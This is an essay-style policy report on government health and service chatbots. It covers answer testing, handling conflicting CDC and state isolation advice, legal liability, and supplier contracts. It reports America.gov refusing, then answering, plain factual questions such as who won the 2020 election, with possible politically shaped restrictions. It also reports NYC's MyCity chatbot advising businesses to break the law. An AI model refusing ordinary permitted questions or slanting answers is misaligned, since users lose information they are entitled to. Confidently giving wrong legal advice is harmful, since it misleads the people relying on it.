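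To find out why an answer is wrong, a tester has to open the page that the chatbot cites. If the page contains the same error, a better model won't help and the agency needs to correct the page. If the page is right, the system is at fault and may have misread the passage or added information that isn't there. The page may also be outdated and should have been removed from the collection.

Each chatbot answer needs separate marks for matching the official page and for fitting the evidence. A chatbot that repeated CDC's new text on autism would match the page but not the evidence. Most retrieval tests, including the British PubHealthBench, give only the first mark because they treat the official documents as correct.

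Official sources can also contradict the officials in charge of them. On 10 August, Trump claimed that the United States required 72 "jabs" for children. The America.gov chatbot said that the country did not require this and that the CDC issues guidance for clinicians (Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*). It added that CDC materials had described protecting children from 14 diseases before age 2, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections.

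This answer was right that CDC issues guidance, since states decide which vaccines their schools require. Its figure of 14 diseases may have been outdated, even though the answer was correcting a politician. The administration had been changing the childhood recommendations, and the phrase "have described" doesn't make clear whether the materials it refers to were still in force.

*US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reviewed America.gov's first-day answers and found that they generally followed the evidence in government records even when it contradicted Trump, for example on immigration and elections. A chatbot that answers from documents is harder for a politician to contradict than a spokesperson is, because government employees wrote many of those documents over the years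 for other purposes. This protection lasts only until somebody changes the documents, as CDC did with its autism page.

### Refusals that came and went

America.gov began refusing some political questions within hours of its launch. That morning, its answer to Legum was that grocery prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025, which contradicted Trump. In the afternoon it refused to answer the same question, and by evening it was answering such questions again.

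The chatbot began refusing questions again the next morning. At about 9:15 it declined to tell a reporter who had won the 2020 election, what had happened at the Capitol on 6 January 2021, or where Barack Obama was born (Lotz, 2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*). A colleague in Arkansas did get an answer about the election. By late afternoon the chatbot was answering all three of the reporter's questions.

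Legum described the chatbot as censored, but nobody outside the government has established the cause. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that such questions might fall on the boundary of what the model treats as too political, so chance decides each reply. He also suggested that Gemini and Grok might respond differently, or that some users were getting stored answers. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible but thought the chatbot's restrictions might also be shaping its answers to suit the president or his party.

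Random variation between replies seems unlikely to explain all the results. If each question had an independent 50% chance of being refused, the reporter would have had a 1 in 64 chance of getting three refusals followed by three answers. But the questions were similar, so the model may have tended to refuse them together. A new instruction for all users would explain the reporter's results, but not the answer in Arkansas unless that answer had been stored. A switch between the two models would explain everything the reporters saw, but so would several combinations of causes.

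The White House replied that America.gov would "continue to be updated to provide Americans the most accurate and reliable federal information", but did not explain the refusals. Lotz asked the General Services Administration, a federal agency, about the chatbot's restrictions, but it did not immediately respond.

These were not health questions, but a restriction on political subjects could easily affect health answers. Vaccines, masks and acetaminophen are political subjects in the United States. A pregnant woman who asks whether the president was right about Tylenol needs medical information, but a filter for political content might block her question because it mentions the president. An agency that restricts political answers should test health questions that name politicians, and repeat the tests at different times of day.

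America.gov may store some answers and reuse them for up to two hours. If a health chatbot that gets 3,000 questions a day about isolation did the same, it could send up to 250 outdated answers after its source page and index had both changed. Staff can avoid this by clearing the stored answers whenever they update a page.

The developers plan to let people complete government forms and applications through America.gov in 2027, including enrolment in Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Mistakes could then do more harm, because a wrong answer could lead directly to a wrong application.

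### Whose advice do people trust?

Only 14% of Americans have a lot of trust in federal health agencies such as the CDC to ensure that vaccines are safe and effective, according to KFF's *Better prompting may help reduce AI hallucinations*. Only 16% believe that mRNA vaccines, the type used in several COVID-19 vaccines, are unsafe. KFF's Drew Altman concludes that people are uncertain about vaccines mainly because they no longer know which source to believe.

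KFF's figure is far below the roughly 50% who trusted CDC's advice in the survey TechTarget described. This may be because KFF asked specifically about vaccines and counted only people with a lot of trust.

In that survey 66% trusted their state agency, so between 66% and 100% trusted at least one of the two, depending on how much the two groups overlap. When both agencies give the same advice, naming both should therefore persuade at least as many people as naming only one. When they differ, people may choose the agency they already preferred.

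Public trust is also a poor guide to which agency is right. People may distrust an agency for changing its advice when new evidence arrived, or trust one for telling them what they want to hear.

### Four policies for one question

For more than seven weeks in early 2024, California and CDC gave different answers to one of the most common questions about COVID-19, how long to isolate. CDC kept its five-day isolation rule until 1 March. From 9 January, California's health department told people with symptoms to stay home until they had been free of fever for 24 hours without taking medicine for it and their other symptoms were mild and improving. They then had to wear a mask around other people indoors until 10 days after they fell ill.

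Suppose a shop worker in Fresno, California, fell ill on Sunday 14 January 2024 and tested positive for COVID-19. Her fever ended on Monday evening. On Tuesday night, with a mild cough that is getting better, she asks an official chatbot when she can go back to work. California's advice lets her return on Wednesday in a mask. CDC's advice is to stay home through day 5, which is Friday because Monday was day 1, so she would return on Saturday and lose three more days' pay.

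| Policy | Reply to the shop worker |
|---|---|
| Give only the issuing agency's advice | From a CDC chatbot: "Stay home until Saturday." From a California chatbot: "You can return on Wednesday in a mask." |
| Show dated disagreement | "California, since 9 January 2024: return on Wednesday in a mask. CDC, since December 2021: return on Saturday." |
| Defer to the authority with local legal responsibility | "California's rule applies to you. You can return on Wednesday in a mask." |
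| Refuse and refer to a clinician | "Official advice differs. Please ask a doctor or nurse." |

An official chatbot should give only the advice of the agency that issued it. An agency knows its own rules best and can defend them. Its staff have only one set of pages to follow, which is hard enough when advice changes twice in eight days, as the CDC's did around New Year 2022. Users also know whose advice they are getting.

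But neither chatbot tells the shop worker that other official advice exists. If she asks only the federal one, she loses three days' pay that she could have kept under her state's advice. If she asks both, she gets opposite instructions and no explanation. The policy also makes a chatbot repeat any error on its agency's pages, so it does worst on questions like the one about autism.

**Dated disagreement.** The worker can see that the advice differs and that California's is newer. If she lives with a frail parent, she might decide to wait until Saturday anyway. She is also less likely to feel deceived when a colleague tells her about the other rule.

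The main weakness of showing both agencies' statements is that a user who asked a simple question now has to judge between them. Dates can mislead the user too, because newer advice, such as CDC's 2025 text on autism, isn't always better than what it replaced. On a factual question, showing two statements side by side can also make a settled matter look evenly disputed. The chatbot could correct this by describing the evidence, but someone would then have to decide what the evidence shows.

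A national chatbot that includes each state's guidance is expensive to maintain. An agency that tracked 20 subjects in 50 states would have to keep 1,000 state entries current in addition to its own 20. If staff missed a change in Oregon's guidance, the chatbot would give an outdated answer and attribute it to Oregon.

**The chatbot could follow the authority with local legal responsibility.** In the United States, states hold most of the legal power over isolation within their borders, while federal power mainly covers people arriving from abroad or travelling between states. The worker's state can also consider its own hospitals and infection rates. Under this policy, every official chatbot gives her the same clear answer.

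The chatbot has to know where the user is, though, and someone who lives in Nevada and works in California may need two answers. Local rules are also harder for AI to find, as the lower scores on local questions in the CIVI test showed. The more serious objection is that legal power doesn't make an authority right about medicine. If neighbouring states disagreed about whether a vaccine causes autism, the chatbot would give a different answer in each state, even though only one could be correct.

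The chatbot could refuse to answer and refer the worker to a clinician, who can ask about her health, her job and the people she lives with. For someone with a weak immune system, those details could matter more than either general rule. The American Medical Association tells patients on its site, "The web has millions of answers. Your doctor has yours." Refusing also keeps the chatbot from endorsing advice that may be wrong.

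Referring the shop worker to a doctor is the least helpful of the four options for her. She may not have a doctor, and if she does, the doctor would have to choose between the same two rules. If a chatbot gets 3,000 questions a day about isolation and one in five users follows the referral, clinics and hotlines get 600 extra enquiries a day, which defeats the purpose of using a chatbot in an outbreak. Refusals can also look political, as the reaction to America.gov showed.

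### Choosing a policy by the type of question

No trial seems to have compared these policies, so the choice between them rests on reasoning. A good reply to the shop worker would begin with the local rule, so that she gets an answer right away, and then give CDC's stricter advice and a reason to follow it: "In California you can return to work on Wednesday if your symptoms are still improving. Wear a mask indoors until 24 January. CDC advises staying home until Saturday, which is safer if you live or work with someone at high risk."

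A federal agency that doesn't want to put a state's rule ahead of its own could at least add, "Your state may have a different rule," with a link to the state's page. A link takes much less work to maintain than a copy of the rule, and it can't become an outdated answer, although staff would still have to check that it works. However, some users won't open it.

On questions of fact, however, the chatbot should describe what studies have found and how strong the evidence is, and give the same answer in every state. Asked whether vaccines cause autism, it could say, "Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism." If the agency's page contradicts this, the chatbot's staff may not have the authority to publish that answer. They could still name the medical societies that disagree with the page and link to their advice. If their superiors forbid that too, it is better for the chatbot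 to decline to answer and refer users to a clinician than to repeat a claim the staff know is misleading.

Referral is also right for questions whose answers depend on a person's medical history, such as whether someone who had a severe reaction to one vaccine should take another. The chatbot can still give the general advice first, so a user who waits two days for an appointment has something to follow.

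An agency should choose its policy for each type of question before an emergency and publish it. Users could then check whether a refusal followed a rule that existed before they asked. National and state agencies could also agree to give each other a day's notice of changes to their guidance, so that both chatbots could explain any new difference as soon as it takes effect.

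## Which rules apply, and who is responsible for a wrong answer?

An agency that puts its name on a chatbot is normally responsible for what it tells people, even if a company built it. Someone harmed by a wrong answer may still get no compensation, because many countries protect public bodies from such claims. Several rules and guidelines cover health chatbots, but none sets a deadline for replacing an outdated answer.

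| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Keeping answers current |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, transparency duties | Apply since 2 August 2026 | Nothing |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Applies since 26 May 2021 | Makers must monitor devices after release and correct faults |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products released after 9 December 2026 | A missing safety update can count as a defect |
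| US budget office memo M-25-21 | Issued in April 2025, with some duties due by April 2026 | Agencies must keep monitoring high-impact AI |
| US Information Quality Act | In force, passed in 2000 | The public can ask for corrections |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Government policy, mandatory for departments since 2024 | Departments describe how they maintain a tool |
| WHO guidance on large AI models | Advice only | Recommends audits after release |
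| International Health Regulations | Amended version in force since 19 September 2025 | Nothing specific |

### Telling people that they are talking to AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that talks to people to make sure they know it is AI. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A ministry that hires a company to build its chatbot can therefore be the provider, which would make the ministry responsible for the notice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the duty in detail, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

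A simple menu doesn't need the notice, because the guidelines exclude rule-based automatic answers. They are less clear about a scripted chatbot that uses a trained classifier to pick an approved text. The Commission lists chatbots in public services and health care as covered, but not AI search that retrieves information without generating or changing it. The notice is only a sentence long, so an agency in doubt should include it.

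The notice has to appear by the start of the first conversation, in words such as "You are interacting with an AI system". Calling the chatbot an "assistant" is too vague, and a line in the terms of use is too easy to miss. A telephone bot has to give the notice aloud. One notice is usually enough, but the European Commission lists health advice among the subjects where users will probably need reminders. The chatbot also has to answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is a person.

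Generative chatbots must also mark their output so that software can detect it as AI-generated. Systems in service before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin’ to me*.

Another duty is to label AI-written text published to inform the public about matters such as health. It probably doesn't apply to a reply that only one user can see, but it could apply if an agency uses AI to draft the standard texts that everyone receives. Those texts need no label if a knowledgeable person has checked the facts and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The exemption ends if software changes the text after that person has approved it, so an agency that translates approved replies automatically might have to label the translations.

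A chatbot could follow all these rules and still give last month's isolation period. Member states decide how far regulators can fine public bodies, so a ministry that leaves out the notice may be fined in one country but not in another.

### When a symptom checker becomes a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. A chatbot is probably a device if, when a user types "fever and a stiff neck", it asks about her age and other symptoms, then tells her she may have meningitis and should go to hospital. It is probably not a device if it only replies with the ministry's general page on meningitis.

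The maker's instructions and advertising help establish what the software is for, so a line such as "this is not medical advice" does little to keep a chatbot from counting as a medical device if the agency promotes it as a way to find out what is wrong with you. CDC's Self-Checker, which based its advice on each user's symptoms, would probably have counted as a medical device in Europe.

Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an assessment by an independent body before release, and a significant change may need another. This could delay updates in an outbreak. An agency that expects to change its general advice every few days should keep that advice in a separate chatbot from its symptom checker.

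An AI symptom checker that needs this independent assessment also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, which will bring further duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026. They now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The stand-alone group includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency.

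### Federal rules in the United States

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memos in April 2025, one on how federal agencies use AI (M-25-21) and one on how they buy it (M-25-22). Agencies had to update their policies by December 2025 and put certain governance measures in place by April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The memos don't apply to state or county health departments.

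M-25-21 sets its strictest requirements for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, monitor it afterwards and give people a way to appeal. A chatbot that gives clinic opening hours isn't high-impact, but one that advises people whether to call an ambulance could be. An agency might argue, however, that the user makes that decision and the chatbot only informs it.

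The Information Quality Act gives the public a more direct way to challenge a wrong answer. People affected by incorrect information from a federal agency can ask the agency to correct it. In 2019, OMB told agencies to reply within 120 days unless the person agrees to wait longer.

Professor Bar-Yam wrote to the US health department (HHS) on 24 October and 6 November 2024 to request corrections to COVID-19 information. Molinari (2026), a CDC official, replied on 16 April 2026, 539 days after his first letter. She wrote that the department had prepared responses but that "administrative transformations" in January 2025 had delayed them. She closed both requests because CDC had since changed its guidance and the information they concerned was no longer current. If Bar-Yam objected to the new pages, he would have to make a new request.

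Molinari listed four pages with the current guidance. One of them, on infection control, was dated 24 June 2024, four months before his first letter. CDC may have edited the page without changing the date, as it seems to have done with its isolation statement in December 2021. But if he had objected to that page and its text had not changed, his request should have stayed open.

An agency that replies slowly enough can close almost any request this way without deciding whether the information was wrong. Guidance can change several times in a few weeks during an outbreak, so even a reply within 120 days would often be too late.

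It's also uncertain whether the right to correction covers what a chatbot tells one person. OMB's guidelines exclude correspondence with individuals, and an agency could argue that a generated reply is correspondence. A scripted reply that every user receives is much closer to a published page.

Agencies don't always record how they will comply with the Act when they use AI to write for the public. CDC has been developing a tool that rewrites its web pages in plain language. The tool's entry in the federal AI inventory, HHS's *Sidekick Comms bot Offering User-friendly Tips (SCOUT)*, states that a person will review and edit everything the tool writes. But the entry gives "N/A" for how CDC ensures compliance with the Act. It also gives "N/A" for whether the tool provides information to the public, although the tool's purpose is to help produce pages for CDC's website.

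### The United Kingdom and WHO

British government departments have to publish a record of every algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public. The record names the team responsible and describes how the tool works and how staff maintain it. A user can therefore find out who runs a chatbot, but not whether today's answer is current. Since February 2025, the government's *AI Playbook* has also advised departments to keep meaningful human control over AI and to manage each system throughout its life. The playbook, which replaced an earlier guide to generative AI, isn't law.

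In January 2024, WHO published non-binding guidance on large AI models in health. It recommends that governments require independent audits of such models after release and make sure that people harmed by them can get compensation.

The International Health Regulations are a binding treaty on the spread of disease. Countries amended them in 2024, and the new text requires each country to develop its capacity for risk communication, including dealing with misinformation. A chatbot is one way to do this, but the treaty doesn't require one or set any standard for its answers. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, so they don't bind it.

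### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a generative chatbot in September 2023 to answer questions about owning and running a business. In March 2024, two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it and found it was advising businesses to break the law. It told business owners they could dismiss employees who reported harassment and take a share of their workers' tips. Liu and colleagues recount that it also told restaurants they could serve cheese a rat had bitten. That answer was dangerous, and a health department's chatbot could have given it too.

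The city kept the chatbot online, Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *New York City's AI chatbot*. Mayor Eric Adams said he had told his staff to fix the problems. The city also changed the warning on the page, according to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). The new text called the chatbot "a beta product" and told users to check its answers against the links provided and not to treat them as legal advice. But a restaurant owner who needed the chatbot would probably not know enough to spot a wrong answer.

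In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover government services in general. It was still unreliable that summer, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). Auditors asked twice how a business should dispose of its rubbish. The chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. It couldn't help with a summer camp "for kid 5 year old" but could when the auditors wrote "for 5 year old kid". The auditors pointed out that this puts people who speak English as a second language at a disadvantage. The city's own staff had reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23, including one about who the mayor was.

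The technology office claimed that more than 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate. The auditors recalculated the figures for August 2025 using the number of questions people had asked, and got 84.8% to 92.7%. The office also put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, but its method counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. In July and August, people asked more than 2,200 questions and only 70 users rated an answer. The auditors found that 50 of those ratings, or 71%, were negative. That isn't an error rate either, since annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating.

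The New York City Comptroller recommended structured tests to find the chatbot's flaws. The office that runs the chatbot replied that it already did such tests, but the only evidence it supplied was a one-page summary of a 2023 test. It also had no plans to end the beta phase, which by then had lasted about two years.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, decided to close the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and cited its cost of about $500,000 as an example of waste, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that at the end of January, almost two years after the first reports of illegal advice, his office had no date for taking it down.

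### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner for small businesses, once mentioned a lawsuit over an Air Canada chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government," according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active despite widespread evidence* (2024).

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page on the airline's website with the correct rule, that nobody could claim the reduction after travelling. Moffatt bought the tickets, and the airline refused the claim.

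Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that claim. In February 2024, the tribunal ruled that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. It ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

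Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. This reasoning would count against New York's advice to double-check the chatbot's answers, although Air Canada had not shown a prominent warning like the city's.

### Does the ruling apply to public agencies?

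The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, even in British Columbia. The principle that an organisation can't blame its chatbot should easily apply to a health ministry, which also chooses to put the system on its website. Whether the ministry owes the user compensation is a harder question.

Air Canada had a commercial relationship with Moffatt, which helped to establish that it owed him a duty of care. Canadian courts have been reluctant to find such a duty between health authorities and individuals. In 2006 Ontario's Court of Appeal rejected a claim against the province over a man's death after he caught West Nile virus, because the province owed its duty to the public as a whole. The court used similar reasoning in a 2009 case about SARS. Both cases were about how the province had managed an outbreak. Someone who describes her symptoms to a chatbot and gets wrong advice is in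 a position closer to Moffatt's, so a court might decide differently.

In the United States, the law that allows people to sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims based on misrepresentation. The Supreme Court case *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) shows how such protection can work when official advice is outdated. Charles Richmond, who received a disability pension after working for the Navy, asked a Navy office how much he could earn without losing it. The office gave him a rule that Congress had changed four years earlier, along with an old form that repeated it. He took extra work, exceeded the new limit and lost six months of payments. The court ruled that the government didn't have to pay him, because officials' wrong advice can't authorise a payment that the law forbids.

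That ruling was about public money and wouldn't settle a claim for an injury. But a similar problem could arise if a chatbot misstates the rule for sick pay during quarantine. Kim may therefore have been right that a government is harder to sue than an airline, but this only shifts the loss from the error to the user.

Canadian law has a defence for people who break a rule because they reasonably relied on wrong advice from an official, but it is unclear whether a chatbot's reply counts as such advice. An agency could remove the doubt by promising not to penalise anyone who followed its chatbot in good faith, and by letting users save a dated copy of the conversation.

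The EU's new Product Liability Directive may also let injured people claim against the company that made the software. The directive treats software as a product, but it doesn't treat information as one, so an outdated isolation rule would probably not be covered. A software fault that stopped an emergency warning from appearing might be covered.

### Dividing the responsibility

Suppose a ministry cuts the isolation period from 10 days to 5 on Monday, and a French-speaking user still reads "10 days" on Thursday. If nobody at the ministry approved the new text, the ministry is at fault. If staff approved it on Monday and the supplier didn't release it until Friday, the supplier is at fault, provided its contract set an earlier deadline. If the translator typed the wrong number, the mistake is the translator's, but the ministry should have had someone check it. If WhatsApp failed to deliver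 a correction notice, the ministry's only practical remedy may be to use another channel.

The user has dealt only with the ministry and can't tell which of these happened. The ministry should therefore correct the answer and deal with the complaint first, then settle the cost with its supplier. To find the cause, it needs a record of who approved, translated and released the text, and when.

This requires someone inside the agency who understands the contract. About 80% of the AI projects at the US tax agency, the IRS, involve contractors, according to GAO. The IRS's 13 public voice bots and chatbots handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season. In May and June 2025, the IRS office that manages contracts lost over 40% of its staff, and other officials then struggled to answer questions about existing contracts.

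### What to put in the contract

An agency needs a limit, in hours and including weekends, on how long the supplier can take to release an approved change, because users keep getting the old answer until then.

Government suppliers can be far slower than that. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), covers a scripted IRS chatbot and the live chat linked to it. In July 2025 the IRS asked its supplier to find an error in the live chat statistics, and in December they were still looking for the cause. The chatbot failed to recognise, or answered poorly, 44 of the 53 search terms auditors tried. The Spanish version had no search box, and adding one required a formal change request to the supplier. A health agency should have the right to edit texts and add search terms itself, so that it needs the supplier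 only for changes to the software.

The agency's own staff should be able to remove a single answer, or switch off the whole chatbot, immediately and without asking the supplier. They should practise this before an emergency. The contract should also forbid the supplier from changing the language model without notice, since a new model may answer differently from the one the agency tested.

**Access to logs.** The agency should be able to download complete records of questions, replies and changes, subject to privacy law, and keep them for as long as it needs. The IRS supplier's system kept live chat statistics for only 18 months, so TIGTA could not examine earlier ones. The statistics it did see were unreliable. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once. The chatbot also asked users whether its information had helped, but the IRS never collected their answers.

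The contract should define what the supplier has to measure. The US Social Security Administration has a telephone chatbot that answers 74 common questions. *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general (SSA OIG), reports that automated systems handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 financial year, up from about 300,000 the year before. Until April 2025, however, the agency counted automated responses instead of calls, so one call could count several times. Among callers who answered a survey, 87% said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact, but only people who had spoken to an employee could take the survey, so it can't show whether callers served only by automation got what they needed.

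The agency should own the approved texts, translations, example questions and tests, and receive them in a format another supplier can use when the contract ends. It should also register telephone numbers and messaging accounts in its own name. GAO found that the IRS cancelled a contract for one of its translation tools without consulting the officials responsible for it. Staff had valued that tool because they could improve its glossary of tax terms. A health agency that lost a glossary of medical terms during an outbreak would have to rebuild it while its translations fell behind.

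Payment should depend on the supplier delivering what it promised. New York City paid one company $2.5 million for planning work on the wider MyCity website, but the City Comptroller found no evidence that the company had delivered the detailed plans and cost estimates in its contracts. An agency could hold back part of the fee until another team has used the handover files to run a working copy of the chatbot.
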